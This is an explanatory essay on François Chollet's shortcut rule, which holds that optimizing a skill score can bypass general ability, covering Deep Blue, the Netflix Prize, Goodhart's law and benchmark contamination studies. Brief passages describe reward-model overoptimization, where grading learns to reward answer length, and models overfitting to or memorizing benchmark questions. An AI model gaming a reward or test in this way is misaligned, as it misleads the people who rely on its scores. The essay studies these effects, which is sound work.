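# Chollet's shortcut rule: why optimizing a skill score can bypass general ability

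## What the rule says and where it comes from

The shortcut rule is a rule of thumb that people who try to raise a single measure of success will usually manage it, by any available route, but will sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rule serves mainly as a warning about tests, because engineers can build a system that excels at a task without giving it the general ability that the task was supposed to reveal.

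The rule comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used program for building neural networks. He is criticizing how the field judges its own progress. Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they often treat the score as a proxy, or stand-in, for what they want to know. A shortcut is a way to score well without the ability that the benchmark's designers hoped to detect.

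### From an argument to a name

Chollet made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before the rule had its name. He observed that optimizing for one metric, or a set of them, "often leads to tradeoffs and shortcuts" in whatever isn't being measured. Later in the paper he put it more broadly, writing that once the objective is settled, the work of finding a solution "will be prone to taking all shortcuts available", whether that work is "gradient descent or human-driven research". Gradient descent is the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers step by step to reduce its error. The argument applies to both training and research. A network can come to rely on surface textures in photographs because textures are enough to get the labels right, and a research community can spend decades on a program that plays one game.

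The name "shortcut rule" comes from Chollet's textbook. It was in a section heading by the second edition of 2021, as the notebook for that edition's last chapter, Chollet's *Conclusions*, shows. The word "shortcut" appears throughout his 2019 paper, but the phrase "shortcut rule" does not. He came close to the phrase in a December 2019 interview, The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI*, when he said that "once you pick a measure, you're going to take whatever shortcut is available", but he did not use it there either.

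The third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) states the rule in full. Anyone who focuses on "optimizing one success metric" will reach the goal, "but at the expense of everything in the system that wasn't covered" by that metric. Chollet adds, "You end up taking every available shortcut toward the goal."

Chollet's claim is stronger in the textbook than it was in 2019, when he wrote that the trade-offs come "often". In the textbook he drops that qualifier and writes that people who want a system for one specific task will choose the unintelligent solution "100% of the time", because it is always easier to find. The 2019 wording is safer, since his evidence is a handful of well-known cases, which can support a tendency but not a law without exceptions.

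### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The rule depends on a distinction between skill and general ability. Skill is how well a system performs a particular task fixed in advance. General ability, which Chollet usually calls intelligence, is the capacity to acquire new skills across many tasks, including tasks that neither the system nor its makers foresaw.

AI researchers have long disagreed about which of the two they are after. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do what would require intelligence if people did it. That is a definition by skill. Another founder, John McCarthy, cared more about machines that could take on tasks for which nobody had prepared them. Chollet is much nearer to McCarthy. Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks, given three things:

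- its priors, meaning the knowledge that its makers (or evolution) built in before it learned anything;
- its experience, meaning the data or practice from which it learns;
- the difficulty of generalizing, meaning roughly how far the tasks depart from what the system has already met.

If two systems start with similar priors and get the same amount of practice on tasks new to both, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By the same reasoning, a learner that needs hundreds of thousands of hours of practice to pick up a skill is not very intelligent, however well it performs at the end.

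Chollet offers this as a useful definition and says that others may be valid. If intelligence lies in acquiring skills, then performance at a task known in advance cannot demonstrate it, so part of the shortcut rule is true by definition. A follower of Minsky need not accept that part. Whether the systems that reach high scores lack the wider ability is still an empirical question.

Generalization, in Chollet's informal sense, is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Machine learning researchers normally ask only whether a situation is new to the system, for instance whether an image classifier can label photographs outside its training set. Chollet wants a stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, which requires success on situations that are new to both the system and the people who built it. He wants this because builders can put their own foresight into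 a program. For example, a program may solve a type of IQ puzzle only because an engineer studied that type, worked out the method and wrote it down as code.

He also grades generalization by how far it reaches.

*Local generalization* is a system's ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind after seeing many others. For example, a classifier trained on labelled pictures of cats and dogs can sort new cat and dog pictures.

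*Broad generalization* is the ability to handle a whole domain of activity, including unexpected situations, without further help from people. Chollet's example is a domestic robot that could enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

*Extreme generalization* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Humans are the standard example. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet imagines landing a rocket on the moon. A neural network that learned only from launches would need tens of thousands of them, perhaps millions, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

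Some programs do not generalize at all. A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible position plays perfectly, but it never has to handle a new one.

### Two claims in one rule

Chollet's statement of the rule combines two claims that are easier to judge separately. The side-effect claim is that when people optimize for a measure, qualities outside it suffer. The bypass claim is that people can reach the score without the ability it was meant to measure.

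The side effects and the bypass could each occur without the other. A system might predict exactly what its designers wanted, so that its score means what it appears to mean, and still be too slow and complicated to use. Another might be cheap, fast and easy to maintain, but its score might be no evidence of the general ability the researchers were interested in. Chollet illustrates the side effects with a film-rating contest and the bypass with a chess match. Both stories are broadly accurate but need some corrections.

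### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the team that could best improve its predictions of how members would rate films. A team won the prize in 2009. Chollet writes in the textbook that the winners optimized only for accuracy, because the prize was for accuracy, and neglected running cost, ease of maintenance and the ability to explain a recommendation. He adds that Netflix never used the winning system because it was far too complex and needed too much computation.

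Netflix confirmed that it never put the winning system into service, in an account quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*. But it did put two of the contest's algorithms into production, and a blend of the two had brought the prediction error down to 0.88. According to Murray (2016), in course notes at the University of Edinburgh, Netflix adopted variants of singular value decomposition and the restricted Boltzmann machine. The first describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The second is a simple kind of neural network.

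Even these two needed repair before Netflix could use them. Contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion. They also could not adapt as members added new ratings. This is a mild case of the side-effect claim. The contest score ignored capacity and adaptability, and both had suffered, though engineers could restore them with extra work.

Netflix did not adopt the final winning entry, a large ensemble that combined the predictions of many separate models. It tested some of the entry's new methods and found that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". This is close to Chollet's explanation that the entry was "way too complex", but milder, since Netflix was weighing the effort against a small gain. The company also gave a reason that Chollet leaves out, which is that its interest had by then moved from predicting ratings to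 a wider kind of personalization. Even an entry that was light and easy to maintain would have faced that problem.

The episode therefore supports the claim that optimizing one metric has harmful side effects, but it does not show that doing so ruins everything else, since two products of the same contest ended up in daily use. Chollet makes a similar point about Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. He says its winning models can rarely go into production, but he treats this as common knowledge in the field and gives no figures.

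### Chess and Deep Blue

Chollet draws on Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer science pioneer, for the bypass claim. In a 1973 paper, Newell complained that cognitive psychology was accumulating results without getting closer to a theory of the mind. Chess seemed like a way to unify those results. Studies of human players had shown that the game involves search, perception and memory, and Newell added "planning, evaluation, means-ends analysis and redefinition of the situation" and several kinds of learning. As Chollet reconstructs the reasoning, a machine that mastered chess would need these abilities too.

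In the textbook Chocolate-box simplicity gets the better of the chronology.

He presents chess there as a new grand goal that Newell proposed in the 1970s. The 2019 paper correctly says that Newell gave new momentum to a quest that was already long-standing. Newell had worked on a chess program with Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon in the 1950s.

The quest ended in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet puts the "A-star algorithm" at the core of Deep Blue's method, but in his 2019 paper he describes the method as minimax and tree search. The 2019 description is the right one, because A-star finds the shortest route to a goal, as in map directions, and doesn't account for an opponent. Minimax is designed for two-sided games. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies,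 and so on to some depth, which gives a branching tree of positions. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches. Then it works backwards, assuming each side picks its own best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

That procedure doesn't require most of the abilities Newell had listed, although Chollet grants that people do use them to play chess. After the match, researchers knew how to build a chess champion, but neither that knowledge nor the program carried over to anything except similar board games. They had learned little, "if anything", about human cognition. Chollet later told The Verge that people learn nothing about human intelligence from tree search and minimax, and that pursuing skill at video games such as Dota and StarCraft was the same trap.

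The match did show, however, that a machine can play championship chess without general ability, which many researchers in the 1970s had doubted. We therefore can't infer that a machine has general ability from its chess skill alone. But a single case can't show that every system with a high score has bypassed the ability in question.

### When the score is enough

Chollet limits the rule. When people want nothing from a system beyond the task itself, he considers a task score a "perfectly appropriate" way to judge it, but only then. Deep Blue, for example, is a success for someone who wants only a chess machine. In the textbook, he also calls deep learning "incredibly useful" for automating particular tasks.

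Optimizing a skill score becomes a problem when people want a system to handle situations its makers did not plan for, adjust when the task changes, or take on other work. Chollet's examples are self-driving cars and household robots. Adding more metrics helps only to a point, because nobody can list in advance all the situations they would have to cover. Chollet proposes making generality itself the target and testing systems on tasks their developers could not have anticipated, which his benchmark, ARC-AGI, is meant to do.

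## Why a fixed task can be met without general ability

Chollet's verdict on chess rests on an argument that applies to any task engineers know in advance. It has four premises:

1. A person's high skill is evidence of general ability, because people have to use that ability to acquire the skill.
2. If engineers know a task in advance, they can "buy" skill for a machine with built-in knowledge or with data, without making it any better at new tasks.
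3. A narrow solution to one task is easier to find than a general one.
4. Optimization takes the easier route, whether gradient descent or a group of researchers does the optimizing.

The conclusion is that a machine's high skill at a fixed task does not show general ability, though the machine may still have it. Deep Learning with Python makes a stronger claim, that "there is no path from a collection of task-specific skills to general intelligence". The four premises do not support that claim. They establish at most that a machine can reach high skill at a fixed task without general ability, and that people tend to build machines that do so.

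### Human skill and machine skill

Chollet points out that no one is born knowing chess. A strong human player must therefore have learned it with an ability that would also have worked for learning many other skills. A machine's skill can come from a different source.

Chollet uses this difference to answer an old complaint that critics of AI keep changing their standard for thinking. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever a computer managed something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because the researchers who worked out the program did the thinking, and the finished program is no more intelligent than the "ink and paper" of a written proof.

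Even in people, a high score can be wrongly taken as evidence of general ability. The textbook describes a hypothetical student who has memorized three years of exam questions but understands nothing. Only a new problem would reveal this. Designers of intelligence tests also rely on the tasks being new to the people taking them, and assume that nobody has rehearsed them.

### Buying skill

ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, is an early example of skill that came from built-in knowledge. Evans, who wrote the program, gave it a method for solving the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests.

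OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, learned to beat top human players from 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions within days found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet's simplest illustration is a hashtable, a data structure that stores answers and looks them up by key. His version answers each new input with the stored answer to the nearest old one. As an invented example, if a number between 0 and 1 describes each situation in a game, and a stored answer works for any situation within 0.05 of the original, then each answer can cover a tenth of the game. Five well-spaced answers cover half of the game, and ten cover all of it.

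A test on this game alone would show the table's score rising from 10% to 100%, but each stored answer still works only for situations within 0.05 of it. If a rule change produces a situation at 1.5, the table fails because the nearest stored answer is about 0.5 away, and another million examples between 0 and 1 would not help.

Most tasks take more than one number to describe. If there are two, and an answer must be within 0.05 on both, covering the game takes 10 × 10 = 100 stored answers. Three numbers require 1,000 answers, and *d* numbers require 10<sup>*d*</sup>. With twenty numbers, a machine that collected a billion answers every second would need more than 3,000 years to collect all 10<sup>20</sup>.

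Chollet therefore limits the claim to tasks for which engineers can generate unlimited data, such as video games. He contrasts these with driving, citing work in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation.

In 2019 Chollet judged deep learning models to be "conceptually similar" to such a table. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an engineer fixes in advance what counts as "near" in a hashtable, whereas training changes how a neural network compares inputs. Two sentences with no words in common can end up close together because they mean the same thing. More data can then help the network generalize further from each example, as well as giving it more examples. So the hashtable proves that skill can grow without generalization improving, but not that this happens in every learning system.

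### What a narrow solution costs

Chollet says a narrow solution is always easier to find because a fixed task can be described as precisely as anyone likes, so the solution doesn't need to handle surprises. Whether it also takes fewer resources depends on how many tasks there are.

In an invented example, preparing a system for one task takes 1 unit of effort. Building general ability takes 10 units, once, and gives the same gain on every task.

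| Tasks foreseen | Preparation at 1 per task | Preparation at 0.01 per task | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

If preparing for each task takes 1 unit of effort, preparation takes less effort than general ability for fewer than 10 tasks and more effort for more than 10. If automation reduces preparation to 0.01 units per task, the crossover moves to 1,000 tasks, which makes the shortcut attractive over a much wider range. A good deal of preparation was still manual in 2025, when, according to the textbook, more than 25,000 people worked full time reviewing language models' failures and supplying better answers.

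Preparation doesn't help with tasks that nobody foresaw. Suppose two systems will each face five foreseen tasks and five unforeseen ones. Preparing the first system takes 5 units of effort and lets it handle the five foreseen tasks, while giving the second general ability takes 10 units and lets it handle all ten. Both systems would get the same score on a benchmark of only the five foreseen tasks.

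The example also shows that Chollet's "100% of the time" is wrong, because the narrow route takes less effort only below the crossover. The comparison also changes once somebody has built a general system, because the next person with a task can use it with very little effort.

The claim that optimization takes the easier route also needs qualifying. Gradient descent makes small adjustments that reduce the error, without comparing how much effort different finished solutions would take. Researchers may also want general ability for its own sake.

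### When the target is very broad

This example raises the most serious objection to the shortcut rule. If general ability takes less effort than separate solutions above some number of tasks, an optimizer that takes the easiest route to a broad enough target will end up with general ability, for the same reason that chess programmers ended up with tree search.

Text prediction is the leading candidate for such a target. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the many methods of modern AI are "mostly harnessing the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data.

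Developers call this stage pretraining and measure success at it with a single number, the loss. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains the calculation. The model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Its surprisal at the piece that actually follows is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to that piece. A probability of 1/2 gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average surprisal over the whole text, which is 2 bits if the text has only these two pieces. Training lowers this average.

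A lookup table would not work as a shortcut for predicting text, because almost any long passage is new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible strings of five words. To predict unfamiliar text well, a model has to learn regularities that carry over from one passage to another, including those found in arithmetic, law, chess commentary and computer code.

OpenAI's models became more capable as they got better at predicting a fixed set of the company's own code, which it kept out of training. Lower scores mean better prediction. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, a Chinese news report on Pachocki's post, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason effectively in steps. Models below 0.8 had transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics,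 and at about 0.76 they were solving long-open mathematical problems one after another.

This is hard to reconcile with the rule as the textbook states it, because developers optimized one metric and abilities it does not directly measure also improved. But the figures do not isolate prediction as the cause, since the models had further training before anyone used them for mathematics.

### Scores that rise together

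Comparing scores across benchmarks provides a second kind of evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on it in April 2025, and its GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. Such a scale is useful only if models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the others.

Psychologists have long known of a similar pattern in people. Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying ability, the *g* factor. Gurevich (2024) notes in *On a measure of intelligence* that researchers still debate the *g* factor but widely accept the correlation.

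Chollet accepts it too, and compares it to physical fitness. Someone who tested people at running, swimming and sit-ups would find the results correlate, and could extract a general factor of fitness. That would not mean fit people can handle any physical task, for example on the surface of Venus.

Correlated scores across tests are weaker evidence of general ability in machines than in people. A general ability would produce them, but so would a large budget, since a company that can afford to prepare for one benchmark can usually afford to prepare for twenty. A combined index doesn't show how strong the correlation is, because anyone can average any set of tests. Problems that developers could not have prepared for are more informative.

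### Unpublished physics problems

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed best, solving 49 with web search and 46 without. It ran in Codex, a general-purpose harness (the software around a model that lets it use tools). With search, the average cost was under $3 per problem. Several of its answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions.

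One problem concerns a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole, in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper treats a similar case in five dimensions. The expected route is to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and write a program to solve them, taking care where they break down. When they had web search, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, applied the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as a lookup table would. GPT-6 Astra adapted the formulas correctly.

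Nobody had built a system specifically for these 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues used off-the-shelf agents, so the easy way to meet this target was to use an existing broad system.

The result is limited evidence of general ability. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. The agents did nearly as well without web search, which suggests that they had memorized much of the literature. Some contributors had used AI tools on their own problems, so the answers may have leaked. In the team's experience, agents are also poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier, related one that is still interesting, though the team did not measure this. The test is therefore evidence of broad generalization within physics calculations, but not of extreme generalization, because the problems stay close to published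 work.

### Coverage and adaptation

Chollet's first reply to the breadth objection is that covering many tasks is different from adapting to new ones. He made this point in 2019 about sets of language tests such as GLUE, whose tasks every developer knew. He wrote that adding more known tasks "does not produce a qualitatively different kind of evaluation". In the textbook, he says that a language model acquires millions of small text-processing programs during training and then only retrieves them.

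The reply still holds against combined scores on familiar benchmarks. It is less effective against TheoPhysEval, whose problems were new to the developers even though the field was not. Settling the matter would require measuring how new a problem is to a system trained on most of the physics literature.

Chollet's proposed measure takes the length of the shortest program that solves the task starting from the best training solution, and divides it by the length of the shortest program that solves the task from scratch. A result near 0 means training supplied nearly everything needed to solve the task, and a result near 1 means it hardly helped.

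Gurevich shows that the difficulty depends on the programming language. If the two shortest programs have lengths 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million to both lengths, it is almost exactly 1. There is also no general way to compute or even approximate these lengths, so in practice people have to judge how new a task is.

Gurevich doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, although he agrees that such efficiency is one sign of it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that AI systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on performance.

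### The textbook's claims about language models

Chollet backs his reply with a list of things that language models could not do in 2025, but parts of it are out of date. He wrote that they were "entirely incapable" of function composition, meaning chaining known operations into a new procedure. That claim no longer holds, because two models solved 46 of the 50 physics problems without web search, and those problems require function composition.

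He also wrote that models add large numbers with only about 70% accuracy unless they run code. The physics agents could write and run scripts, so their success doesn't show whether they can add large numbers unaided, though this weakness matters less when an agent can run code.

A third claim was that models give the stock answer to a familiar puzzle, such as the Monty Hall probability problem, even when someone has changed the details. Strong models still sometimes make this kind of mistake. On one physics problem, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make the mistake when it had no web search. This is a much milder weakness than the textbook describes when it calls a model "helpless" without a direct equivalent in its training data.

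### Prediction or reasoning during the test

Chollet's second reply is that the important gains came from test-time adaptation, meaning reasoning, search or learning that a system does on a new task during the test. He thinks that a model that only predicts text cannot recombine what it knows, and that systems began to show real flexibility in 2024, when developers added test-time adaptation.

OpenAI's figures support him for the period he was writing about. Text prediction barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the prediction stage and from the shift to reasoning models. According to 杨's summary, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves performance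 without lowering perplexity.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the same data as a sign that the method has not reached its limit. Better scores from larger models are consistent with the textbook, so a falling loss alone does not refute it. But recent gains in ability have come alongside better prediction, and Chollet's reply fits these gains less well than it fit earlier ones.

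Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate progress that comes from better text prediction from progress that comes from everything added to it, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose underlying text prediction was equally good, scores on Epoch's index still rose about half as fast (plausible range 35% to 75%) as the overall trend for the best such models. On this estimate, the two sources contribute roughly equally, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' private models.

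Text prediction and test-time reasoning are also hard to separate. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". If that is right, text prediction supplied much of what test-time reasoning uses. Chollet was right that prediction alone was not enough, but the breadth objection survives in a weaker form, since optimizing one very broad measure produced much of the ability.

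### What evolution optimized

Chollet says that brains began as stores of fixed behavior and that insect brains still work this way. As animals' surroundings became less predictable, he argues, evolution could no longer encode every response in their genes, and the brain then "optimized for adaptability and generality themselves".

Taken literally, this supports the rule, because general ability appeared when it became the target. But natural selection doesn't target adaptability separately. It favors traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and adaptability did so where conditions kept changing. On that reading, selection on a single measure, surviving offspring, produced general ability without targeting it directly, as the breadth objection predicts.

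Insects fit the rule better, because fixed behavior was enough for them to meet the same measure. The difference was how varied and unpredictable the situations were, and the same factor decides the cost example. Animals also had to survive in situations that evolution had not prepared them for, whereas a text predictor trains on text that people have already written.

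## How the rule relates to Goodhart's law and what benchmark scores show

The best-known warning about optimizing a measure is Goodhart's law, which is decades older than Chollet's shortcut rule. The two overlap, but they are different reasons to distrust a score, and checking them requires different tests.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with bank deposits, and restricts deposits to restrain spending. People start keeping their money in other forms, spending continues, and deposits no longer predict it.

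The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She left out Goodhart's qualifier "tend to", much as Chollet's textbook leaves out the "often" in his 2019 paper.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can fail:

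- *Regressional*: picking the highest scores also picks whatever makes the score differ from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop matching the damage.
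- *Causal*: acting on the proxy changes it without changing the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades has taught them nothing.
- *Adversarial*: people with goals of their own exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The regressional variant can be written as *M* = *G* + error, where *M* is the measure and *G* is the goal. If *G* and the error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, half of any lead over the average is probably error. A system 20 points above average on *M* would then be about 10 points above average on *G*. Choosing a system with a higher *M* still brings a higher *G*, but the gain in *G* is smaller than the gain in *M*.

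This mild result depends on very large errors being rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if such errors are common enough compared with very large values of *G*, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the top scores.

The claim that optimizing a skill score can bypass general ability best fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In people, general ability produces skill through practice, and skill produces the score. Engineers who build the skill directly raise the score without raising general ability. If the benchmark's designers want to learn about ability and the engineers just want a high score, the case also fits the adversarial variant.

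The side-effect claim is harder to relate to Goodhart's law because it doesn't require a proxy. A company that wants faster cars may end up with cars that use more fuel, even if it measures speed correctly.

### A link that may never have held for machines

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization makes the relationship between proxy and goal collapse, so the relationship has to exist first. Chollet's argument about chess starts from a relationship in people, who need general ability to become good at the game. Nobody had observed that relationship in machines, and if it never held for them, optimization cannot have weakened it.

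The shortcut can occur without competitive pressure. A hobbyist who writes a perfect tic-tac-toe program, with no prize or leaderboard to pursue, still produces a program with complete skill at the game and no general ability. Competition explains why people spent decades making chess programs stronger, but not why they learned so little about anything else from that strength.

Assuming that the relationship between skill and general ability in people also holds for machines is ordinary extrapolation, and it would be a mistake even if nobody were optimizing the score. Someone could stretch the extremal variant of Goodhart's law to cover it by treating machines as a region where that relationship breaks down.

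The two problems need different remedies. People who worry about Goodhart's law hide the test or change the questions. Secret games would not have exposed a flaw in Deep Blue's score, because the score accurately measured its skill at chess. Only the inference from that skill to general ability failed. New questions of the same kind can show whether a score reflects skill, but testers need different kinds of tasks to find out whether the skill reflects general ability.

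Language models are a less clear case than chess programs. Their scores on different benchmarks rise together, so their skill may be linked to wider ability, and optimizing for those scores could weaken that link.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name construct validity, which is roughly whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines it as how well a score supports a claim about the thing being studied. By this definition, the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

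Their worked example is GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They consider it a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but want more clarity when people extend that interpretation to "logical reasoning".

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what the benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

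An article that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test, so these figures measure how researchers justify benchmarks rather than how many benchmarks are invalid. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Agreement between two reviewers reading the same article was only moderate.

### Accidental cues and researchers' choices

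Shortcut learning, which Geirhos and colleagues described in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), is a narrower idea with a similar name. It occurs when a trained model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its data. For instance, a network may recognize cows by the grass around them and then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example involving language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that grades answers may learn to reward length. Developers who select the answers it scores highest will then get longer answers that are no better.

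In both cases the model lacks even the skill that its score suggests, whereas Deep Blue had the skill. Its shortcut was its designers' decision to use search, which no study of accidental cues would have found. Chollet's rule covers both kinds of shortcut.

### Rewriting a familiar test

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked whether GSM8K scores reflected real skill. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, and kept it private.

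The team tested whether the new problems were harder, since that could also explain a drop in scores. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, which suggests that the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The largest drop on the new problems was 8%. Models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, a sign that they had overfitted, or become better at the benchmark's own questions than at equivalent new ones. But the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no gap. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so although some scores were inflated, most of the skill they measured was real.

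Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the strongest models' results. The models' developers may have been more careful to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may have learned to reason well enough that having seen the questions made no difference. The team leans toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

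Memorization also explains only part of the overfitting. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but one of the most overfit models gave it a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score. Developers' use of the benchmark can therefore overfit a model to questions that were never in its training data. Chollet's rule predicts this kind of overfitting, which a search of the training data would not detect.

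### Newer comparisons

*Test of Time* (2025) summarizes studies from 2023 onward that reworded existing questions or generated new ones, and notes that scores consistently fell. By 2026, researchers were running similar comparisons on long programming tasks.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's developers wrote its tasks from scratch to limit leaks into training data. The two models tested still scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower on MaxxBench.

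Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports how six other models scored on both an old and a new edition of the company's coding benchmark. All eight results are below.

| Model | Comparison | Original or older tasks | Changed or newer tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSWE and MaxxBench | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSWE and MaxxBench | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
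| Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

These drops are larger than GSM1k's, but they are weaker evidence of overfitting. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, made the new edition harder on purpose. The new edition's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, so even a model with no special preparation for the old edition should score lower. MaxxBench changes tasks' requirements, which can also make them harder.

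The unequal drops on FrontierCode are still informative. Six models that scored within 8 points of one another on the old edition were spread over almost 22 points on the new one. Either some had been tuned more narrowly to the old tasks, or the old tasks were too easy to separate them. In both cases, the models differed in skill much more than their old scores suggested.

### Test questions in the training data

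Direct evidence of memorization avoids the problem of matching difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines four base models, which have had little or no training beyond text prediction. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in its input.

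ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, including the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of them. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, none of the four models reproduced anything.

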